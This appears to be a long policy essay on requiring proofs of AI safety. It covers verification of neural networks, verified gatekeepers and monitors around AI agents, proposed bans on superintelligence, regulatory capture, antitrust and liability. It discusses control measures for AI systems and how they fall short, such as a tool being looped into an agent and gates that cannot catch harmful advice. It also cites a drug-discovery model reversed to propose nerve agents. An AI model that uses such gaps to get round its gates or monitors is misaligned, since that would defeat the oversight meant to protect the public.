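Tegmark and Omohundro recommend formal verification for power grids and other critical infrastructure. This use of proofs doesn't depend on the other side's honesty. If a state proves that nobody can control its grid without valid credentials, the proof holds against an attack from a hidden data centre as well as a declared one, although an attacker could still use stolen credentials. A state can begin this verification without a treaty.

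### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have announced nothing about proofs. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in New York in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to talk again in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

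Even a warning channel needs domestic law. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

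In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ noted that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. If Trump means both statements, a proof requirement has a better chance in an agreement between the two countries than in a worldwide treaty. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,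 tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the Trump-Xi agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

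A proof could partly support this promise. Engineers could build a gate into a weapon's control system and prove that no launch command gets through without valid signatures from two officers:

$$\text{launch} \Rightarrow \text{signature}_1 \wedge \text{signature}_2.$$

The proof would show that somebody had used both keys, but not that either officer had considered the decision. It would also leave open Centrum.cz's question of whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. And a rival would have to believe that every weapon had the gate, so a state would have to let foreign inspectors near some of its most secret equipment.

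UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the United States and China confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Proof of a narrow property could be one such requirement, but American negotiators would be asking China for more than they require at home. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, under the voluntary White House accord, six American companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

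## Whether a proof requirement would ban general-purpose AI

A law that forbids anyone to deploy an AI system without a proof of safety would in effect ban large general-purpose models if nobody can prove that they are safe. Legislators would need a much stronger reason to ban the chatbots and coding assistants that people use than to set a safety standard for those products.

A proof requirement would ban general-purpose AI if nobody could supply the proof, and whether anyone can depends on what the law asks for. The law might require proof that a model's answers never lead to disaster, or only that the model can't contact certain computers. The proof might have to cover the model itself or a gatekeeper program around it. Nobody can meet the strictest version of the requirement, but engineers could meet the mildest one today.

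### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, so engineers can prove things about it. Suppose a tiny network takes a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and calculates

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges shows only that $y$ is at most 2, which doesn't prove the specification. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is zero or more, $b$ is 0, and if $x$ is negative, $a$ is 0. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, so the specification holds for every input.

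Each unit like $a$ or $b$ can double the number of cases. A network with 100 of them might need $2^{100}$ cases, about $10^{30}$, unless the verifier can narrow the ranges enough to settle most units without splitting.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. A typical problem is to show that an image classifier gives the same answer for one picture if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

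The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmark for transformers, the design used in language models, had two networks that its designers had deliberately shrunk to fewer than 80,000 parameters each. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the same classifier was the largest, and the same two transformers were used. This is only weak evidence that progress has stalled, because people propose problems that they expect the programs to handle. Still, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to be useful. A model with two billion parameters has about 26,000 times as many as the larger of those two transformers.

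Making a network easier to verify also lowers its accuracy. One classifier in the contest, trained with verification in mind, labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66% of the set that the label is correct and stays the same under small pixel changes. A classifier trained to withstand pixel changes four times as large labels 57% correctly, and the proof succeeds for 35%. Ordinary classifiers label about 99% of the same photographs correctly.

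These programs also don't necessarily produce anything a regulator could check. Ladner and colleagues list producing proofs when a property holds as a long-term goal for the contest. For now, people mostly have to trust the verifier, and the program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas chips round their results. A verifier can allow a margin for rounding, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in thinking that the mismatch makes these verifiers' conclusions irrelevant. But the margin makes proofs about large networks even harder.

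*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that existing verification methods work only on small networks and that most defences for language models have no provable guarantee. But it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, are more pessimistic. They point out that even proving that a language model always starts its sentences with a capital letter is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. However, a developer needs a proof for only one network, and chip designers solve NP-complete problems every day. More easily, the developer could add a short program that capitalises the first letter of every sentence the model writes, and prove that the program works. The system as a whole would then obey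 the rule, although the network inside it would remain unverified.

The argument that a proof requirement would ban general-purpose AI is weak where a simple program can enforce the required property, as it can for rules on capital letters, network addresses and spending limits. The argument is strong for harmful advice, because nobody can write a short program that recognises it.

### Crash tests, cells and bridges

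Stanovsky and colleagues also think that tests can't replace proofs. A regulator can use a crash test at 50 km/h to draw conclusions about lower speeds, because physics relates speed to force. Deep learning has no comparable theory. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on a list of requests in which every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using it.

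They overstate the contrast with other products. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and testing a drug on a random sample of patients supports conclusions about similar patients even without a theory of how the drug works. For a chatbot, their argument holds mainly for requests unlike the tested ones, such as those from hostile users. They propose requiring human approval for risky uses of deep learning, which would amount to a ban on autonomous AI in those uses.

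Even a proof about everything a model can write would not establish what its answers do in the world. Nobody has complete rules for biology or society, and nobody has measured a human body or a country closely enough to start an accurate simulation. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes, which was close to the limit of the field. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which Google researchers helped to publish in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes. Engineers therefore prove things about the parts they can describe fully. NASA's engineers formally checked electronics that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land.

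Advocates of formal methods reply that physicists know the basic laws of everyday matter, and that engineers derive working rules from them without simulating every atom. Bridge designers already follow such rules, and software could prove that a design obeys them.

This is a good answer for bridges, but the rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses, and a capable AI system is well suited to that search. The strongest case for proofs is therefore in computing, where engineers can choose designs simple enough to verify. Even there, an engineer can prove that a program resists attack but not that it will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's database, because that proof would need an exact model of every database the program might contact.

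### What AI-written proofs change

Writing proofs used to be slow and expensive, but it is quickly getting cheaper. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof. The work suits them because they can guess freely: if a model proposes a wrong invariant for a program, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The best results still depend on access to the strongest models and a lot of computing power.

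OpenAI's 700 or so mathematical manuscripts are one sign of the change, and the verification contest is another. A two-person team built the second-place program, Vibecheck, in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

Both examples had clear goals, but a specification can be wrong even when the task seems obvious. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a sorting program and a proof that its output is in order. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. AI can help find such gaps by looking for absurd programs that meet the specification, but a person has to decide what counts as absurd. That judgment is easy for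 sorting but very hard for a requirement such as "never helps anyone make a weapon".

ARIA's programme for this research has changed course as AI has improved. It began in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained that it had dropped a plan to fund specialised machine learning because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

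His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new direction in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. In September, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI for much of the work, while a separate team attacks the results. The programme has £59 million and ends in late 2027.

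One of the best-funded attempts to constrain powerful AI with proofs now mainly uses AI to prove things about other software. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, because people will still have to audit those. AI is removing most of the difficulty of writing proofs for software that engineers design to be provable. It has helped less with writing specifications, and it hasn't yet produced a proof about the parameters of a large model.

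### Four systems under the requirement

Whether a general-purpose AI system could pass depends on whether the law requires a proof about the system's effects, a proof about a gate, or only an estimate from tests.

| System | Proof about effects | Proof about a gate | Estimate from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid controller | Possible, relative to a model of the grid | Yes | Only for common faults |
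| Coding agent | Only for effects that the specification describes | Yes, for each program | Yes, for accidental errors |
| Chemistry model | No | Yes, for orders to machines | Weak against misuse |
| Chat assistant | No | Only for the tools it uses | Weak against misuse |

**Power-grid controller.** Engineers can prove that a controller keeps a grid stable by finding a quantity that always shrinks. Suppose the controller at least halves the grid's deviation $x$ from its normal frequency every ten seconds. If $V(x) = x^2$, then

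$$V(x_{t+1}) \le \tfrac{1}{4}V(x_t),$$

so a grid that starts within 0.2 hertz of normal never drifts further away. That limit is an invariant, like the one in the adder's proof. Mathematicians call $V$ a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, Ammann suggests training a neural network to find one.

She concedes that an ordinary proof for a neural controller may be intractable, and the existing examples are small. The contest's Lyapunov benchmark, a model of a small drone, has 275 parameters. Its power-grid benchmark has up to 680,000, but it only checks whether a network's plan roughly respects the limits of lines and generators, and its designers say that its disturbances don't exactly match physical laws. A more practical design adds a monitor that switches to a simple backup controller when the neural one goes wrong. Engineers must then prove that the monitor and the backup keep the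 grid safe whatever the neural controller does, though the proof covers only the faults in the world model, such as the loss of the largest power station.

A coding agent whose programs all come with proofs could pass even though nobody can verify the agent itself, because the checker rejects any program that fails its specification. The proofs would not cover what the agent does while it works, so the law would also have to require a gate on its network access to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. With both in place, a very capable general model could legally write software, as long as somebody approved a specification for each program. Customers often can't say exactly what they want until they have seen a first version, so the rule would suit cryptographic software much better than a website.

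**Chemistry model.** Suppose a model designs molecules and a robotic laboratory makes them. Engineers could prove that no order reaches the robot unless it passes a fixed rule, such as a check against a list of banned compounds. They could not prove that every permitted molecule is harmless, because that would require a model of biology that does not exist. The list would also miss new poisons. In 2022 a small American drug company reversed the goal of its own model so that it sought toxic molecules. Within six hours it had about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that the model predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Like any gate, the check on orders would not stop the model from giving recipes to people.

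**Chat assistant.** A chat assistant mainly produces text, which people can use for anything, so most of its effects occur after the last point at which a gate could check them. Sound bounds for language models cover one prompt at a time, and a model that recognises 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. A developer could prove that an assistant never sends an email without permission, but that proof would not cover harmful advice. The developer could also restrict the assistant to a list of approved answers, but it would then no longer be general-purpose. A law that requires proof that an assistant's advice never contributes to a catastrophe would therefore ban chat assistants as they exist now.

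### Replies to the ban argument

Russell accepts that the requirement would stop companies for a time. In February 2026 he told Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that a moratorium on AI development could be very short, because anyone who developed safe AGI tomorrow could go ahead. But he also said that companies probably don't know how to stop their systems from doing unacceptable things, and that it looks as if systems built the current way will never be safe. Together, these remarks imply that the pause would end only if companies built AI differently.

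Nobody knows how long that would take. If there were a 20% chance each year that somebody found a workable method, the average wait would be five years, with an 89% chance of success within ten. If the yearly chance were 2%, the average wait would be fifty years, with an 18% chance of success within ten. A requirement would probably raise the yearly chance, because companies would have billions of dollars at stake.

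Russell thinks the companies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. By his account, some have told him that if they can't work out how to comply, the public isn't entitled to protect itself. He is right that a company's inability to show that its product is safe is no argument for selling it. But the public loses something if a useful product that is in fact safe enough is kept off the market.

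Another reply is that the proof can cover a gate instead of the model, as it would for the coding agent and the chemistry robot. Hatfield-Dodds argues that any attempt to allow only harmless "tools" faces a difficulty, because somebody can turn a tool into an agent by asking it, in a loop, for a robot's next commands. A gate on the robot would catch this, but a proof about the tool alone would not.

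If the law accepts an estimate from tests, almost any developer can comply, so the law would no longer ban general-purpose AI, but it would no longer require proof either. Requiring a sound upper bound would be a stricter compromise, but for a chat assistant such a bound is nearly as hard to obtain as a full proof.

A threshold based on training would exempt most AI systems, probably including the grid controller, but the most capable general-purpose models would be above any sensible threshold. Tegmark and Omohundro more or less accept the ban argument's conclusion for these models, since they expect that powerful deployed systems will mostly not be neural networks. By their account, then, the requirement would ban today's kind of model in its most powerful uses and allow a replacement that doesn't exist yet.

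### Open prohibitions

Some campaigners want an explicit ban, but only on superintelligence. Miotti describes several such efforts in a September 2026 opinion article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. On 8 September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban. More than 70 parliamentarians urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. Miotti is not a neutral source, because he founded ControlAI, the group that campaigns for the bill. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced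 legislation with similar aims.

These bans would not be absolute. The 2025 letter asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Miotti defines superintelligence partly as AI that no human can control, so a system that somebody could provably control would fall outside his definition. The remaining difference from a proof requirement is mostly who decides when the ban ends. A proof requirement would lift it for any developer whose proof passes the checker, while the letter would keep it in place until scientists and the public agree to end it.

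An explicit ban makes its immediate effect clearer than a proof requirement does. Voters who hear "safety standard" may not realise that no chat assistant could meet it. Supporters of a proof requirement could answer this objection by publishing, with the bill, a list of which existing systems would pass and which would fail on the first day. A ban on superintelligence is also unclear, because a developer can't tell before training whether a system will be able to overpower governments. Lawmakers would have to set a limit on a stand-in such as the amount of computation, and some harmless systems would exceed it.

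A proof requirement may be less stable than an explicit ban. Officials can weaken the requirement gradually, without a public vote, by approving a looser specification or a simpler world model, and companies that are losing money would press them to do so every year. Legislators would have to repeal a ban openly. But a ban with no clear way to lift it gives companies no reason to look for a safe method, and its supporters may find it hard to defend if somebody claims to have found one. A legislature could combine some advantages of each by prohibiting systems above a threshold and allowing only itself to change the specification that must be met to lift the prohibition.

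The explicit ban might also be easier to pass. Nobody uses a superintelligent system yet, so banning one would take nothing from voters or from companies' current revenue, though it would threaten the returns investors hope for. A proof requirement that covered advice from today's chat assistants would turn the users and businesses that rely on them into opponents. Lawmakers could avoid most of that opposition by starting with properties that existing products can meet with a gate.

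## Whether the requirement would protect the largest companies

A proof requirement that existing products can meet might still be too expensive for small companies. Proving a system safe costs about the same whether it has ten customers or ten million. Suppose it costs $50 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could recover that in a year by raising its prices 0.1%. A company with $100 million in revenue would have to raise its prices 50%, and would probably lose its customers.

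The $50 million figure is only an illustration, since nobody has yet produced such a proof for a frontier model. A new company would be even worse off, because it would have to pay before it had any revenue, and the attempt might fail. If half of all attempts failed, investors would spend an average of $100 million per successful proof.

Proof of safety would be only one of the costs of entering the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that frontier AI systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that five to ten American firms make them. A $50 million proof would add only 2.5% to the costs of a company spending $2 billion. The burden would fall mainly on companies that adapt someone else's model for a few million dollars, because the proof could cost them more than the product.

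Ordinary evaluation can already be expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds smaller language models for businesses, had annual recurring revenue of about $240 million, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI*. Evaluation on Anthropic's scale would use up about five-sixths of that revenue.

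### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics raised the fixed-cost argument in September 2026 against Amodei's plan to pace the frontier, which relied on audits and embedded evaluators rather than proofs. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an approval process that would override product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. If they didn't simply slow down, he wrote, their campaign would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture".

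Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made a similar charge the same day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, calling the leading companies a cartel. But he agrees that AI needs guardrails. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that two days later he said the risks were real and that government and the public should find the solutions in consultation with industry. Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, so he has an obvious interest in the outcome, as they do.

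Gomez's best evidence comes from credit ratings. In 1975 the American securities regulator needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three firms official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Gomez writes that there were still only three 25 years later. The regulator had admitted four more, but mergers had absorbed them all by 2000. Congress opened the process in 2006, and about ten firms now have the status, but the original three still account for more than nine in ten ratings.

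Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. The board could reject an airline because it thought existing airlines already served a route well enough. A proof checker can't reject a company for that reason, because it accepts any valid proof from anyone. Large companies that wanted to keep newcomers out would have to influence the specification that proofs must satisfy.

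### The waiver for a joint slowdown

Anthropic also wants rivals to be able to coordinate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, and conceded that some of this would be legally difficult. The Sherman Act, America's main competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually find agreements between competitors to limit output illegal without considering the reasons for them.

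Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall under that rule. Even if a court weighed the reasons for the pause, it might reject safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's defence that competitive bidding endangered the public by lowering the quality of engineering. Felstead adds that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

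Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry that would protect their position. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. OpenAI also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

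Part of this dispute is about two different activities, sharing information about threats and agreeing on when to release models. Companies can probably share technical information about threats already, since American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. Agreeing on when to release models is much riskier. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only the sharing of information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies have also sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Four subscribers have already proposed a class action accusing Anthropic,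 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

A proof requirement would make most of the antitrust waiver unnecessary. Felstead says that if a statute required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The same should be true if a statute required each company to hold back a model until its proof passed. People who fear a cartel therefore have a reason to prefer a statute to a waiver. The companies could still gain an advantage by helping to write the specification.

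### Who writes the specification

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body based on a proposal by Hassabis, who expects industry to provide most of its funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes.

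Suppose a committee requires every AI agent to run behind a gatekeeper that uses the encrypted memory of the newest data-centre chips. The rule may have a good safety reason, but a start-up that rents older chips fails it even if its gatekeeper is just as secure. If the rule is written as a formal specification, the start-up can at least identify the line that excludes it and show the authority a safe system that the rule would exclude. The authority could avoid much of the problem by specifying what the gatekeeper must prevent and accepting any proof that it does so.

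A committee can also set the standard too low. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* notes that carmakers worked together on cleaner engines, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies could similarly settle on the weakest specification that suits them all. Small companies could easily meet it, but it would do little for the public.

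Large companies can also outbid everyone else for verification experts. If 200 people could do the work and five companies each hired 30, only 50 would be left for all other developers and the authority.

### Open-weight developers

A proof covers one exact program, but anyone can retrain a published open-weight model. No publisher could comply with a law that made it responsible for every later copy. If the law instead made whoever deploys a copy responsible, publishing could continue, but thousands of small businesses might each need a proof. Townhall argues that Meta has the most to lose from regulation, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can buy or outspend Meta.

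The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares restrictions on open models to an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. American drug law also suggests a solution. Since 1984, it has let a generic manufacturer show that its product is equivalent to an approved drug instead of repeating the full clinical trials, and generics now fill about 90% of prescriptions. A proof requirement could similarly let a business run any open-weight model behind a gatekeeper that someone else has already proved secure. The business would only have to show that it had installed the gatekeeper correctly. The gatekeeper would not prevent the model from giving harmful advice.

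### What other rules did to competition

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks which outside suppliers of tools such as advertising and analytics more than 27,000 websites used before and after that date. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

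Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half afterwards. Many app makers earn very little, so even a modest cost can make them give up. They are much more like companies that adapt a model cheaply than like frontier developers.

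GDPR doesn't require approval before sale, so medical devices are a closer comparison. *Regulating the Innovators*, by the economist Parker Rogers, compares types of device that American regulators moved into a less strict category with types they left alone. After the change, more firms entered, prices fell, and innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. This is good evidence that approval costs protect established firms. The safety result is weaker evidence, because regulators presumably relaxed the rules for devices they already thought were less dangerous.

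Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Commercial aviation is one of them, but two companies build most of the world's large airliners, so an industry can thrive with few manufacturers.

### Ways to spare small companies

The simplest remedy is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They argue that such a high threshold would protect start-ups and reduce pressure towards market concentration. A threshold based on training computation would cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless regulators kept raising it.

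Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Cohere's reported revenue was less than half that revenue threshold. The framework therefore doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic wants rules small rivals can't afford. Exempt companies might still be affected, since Baker Botts expects safety testing and incident reporting to shape future contracts.

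A threshold can also discourage growth. If a company with $490 million in revenue had to buy a $50 million proof on reaching $500 million, it might stop growing or sell itself to a company that already complied. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the cost. They could do little about the risk of exempting small companies, whose models might help someone make a pathogen just as well as a large company's. An exemption would also be harder to combine with a requirement enforced by a lock in the chip, because the lock doesn't detect the chip owner's revenue.

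Another remedy is to share the fixed cost. Suppose $35 million of the $50 million pays for the specification and world model, $10 million for a verified gatekeeper, and $5 million for proving that the company's own product works with them. If a public library supplied everything but the proof, the company with $100 million in revenue would spend 5% of it instead of 50%. A levy of 0.045% on an industry with $100 billion in revenue would pay the other $45 million. Large companies might object to paying for tools that help their rivals, but they would use the tools too.

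The government could also subsidise checking, but running the checker is already cheap, so the money would help more if it paid experts to review small companies' world models. AI-written proofs should lower costs further, but the companies that own the strongest AI models would then be selling a necessary tool to their competitors.

### Proof in place of a reputation

A proof of safety can also help an unknown company compete with a famous one. Customers often can't tell which of two AI systems is safer, so they choose the supplier they have heard of. Similarly, websites may have dropped small suppliers after GDPR partly because they couldn't easily check whether an unfamiliar supplier was obeying the law.

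Suppose a hospital thinks the chance of a $10 million data leak in the coming year is 1% with a famous supplier and 5% with a start-up. The start-up must then charge $400,000 less to make up for the extra risk. If the start-up proves that its system can send patient records only to approved addresses, and the hospital decides that this removes four-fifths of the extra risk, the necessary discount falls to $80,000. The proof is therefore worth $320,000 per customer per year. At that rate, a $5 million proof would pay for itself in a year with 16 such customers, and a $50 million proof would need 157.

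Firefox and Chrome offer some evidence that proofs can help newcomers compete. Some of their verified cryptographic code came from researchers at institutions such as MIT and Inria, a French public research institute, rather than from established software suppliers. But these researchers were already respected in their field, so the proofs weren't the only reason to trust them. A proof also can't show that a start-up will still exist next year, and a customer who can't judge the world model has to trust whoever approved it.

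Large companies would benefit most from a law that made each developer write its own world model, required an expensive new proof for every update, or held publishers responsible for what others did to their models. Small companies would do better if the law covered a few narrow properties, with public specifications and reusable components, and required the authority to accept any valid proof for a low fee. Those conditions are realistic for rules about network access, but much less realistic for proofs about an AI system's effects on the world.

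A large company's support for a rule doesn't settle whether the rule would protect it from competitors. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the article cites George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. But John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that companies sometimes seek regulation to hold rivals back and sometimes out of caution. A rule can also help both a company and the public. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes. Countries have since phased out nearly all of those chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

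## Liability and insurance instead of a proof requirement

Small companies would have less to fear from a law that didn't prescribe how to make AI safe. Liability law lets people harmed by an AI system's mistakes sue its developer for compensation. A developer that expects to pay will look for the cheapest way to prevent harm, which may be a proof or some other method.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices, and without precautions the agent's mistakes would cost other people an average of $20 million a year. The table shows the company's options, with amounts in millions of dollars a year.

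| Precaution | Cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Human review | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Verified gatekeeper | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If the company has to pay for the harm, it will choose the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper cost $9 million, the total cost of that option would be $11 million, and the company would choose human review instead. Legislators don't need to know any of these figures. If the company doesn't have to pay for the harm, doing nothing is cheapest.

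The effect of liability on AI developers depends on its kind. In a negligence case, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that courts in practice compare the company with the rest of its industry, so a developer could skip proofs without being held liable as long as its rivals skipped them too. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, as American companies that blast with dynamite already do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that only strict liability gives AI companies a reason to look for safety methods that are not yet established.

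### A company that can't pay

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to pay at most $10 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk for $50 million a year would spare other people $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $5 million, so the firm wouldn't buy it. Weil wrote in Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care about further harm.

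Trout asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they probably could. He was less sure about smaller start-ups. Some have since grown much larger, and an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams put Anthropic's expected value at nearly $2 trillion. But that value would collapse after a catastrophe. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, so its suppliers might compete with victims for its remaining assets.

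### Weil's damages for near misses

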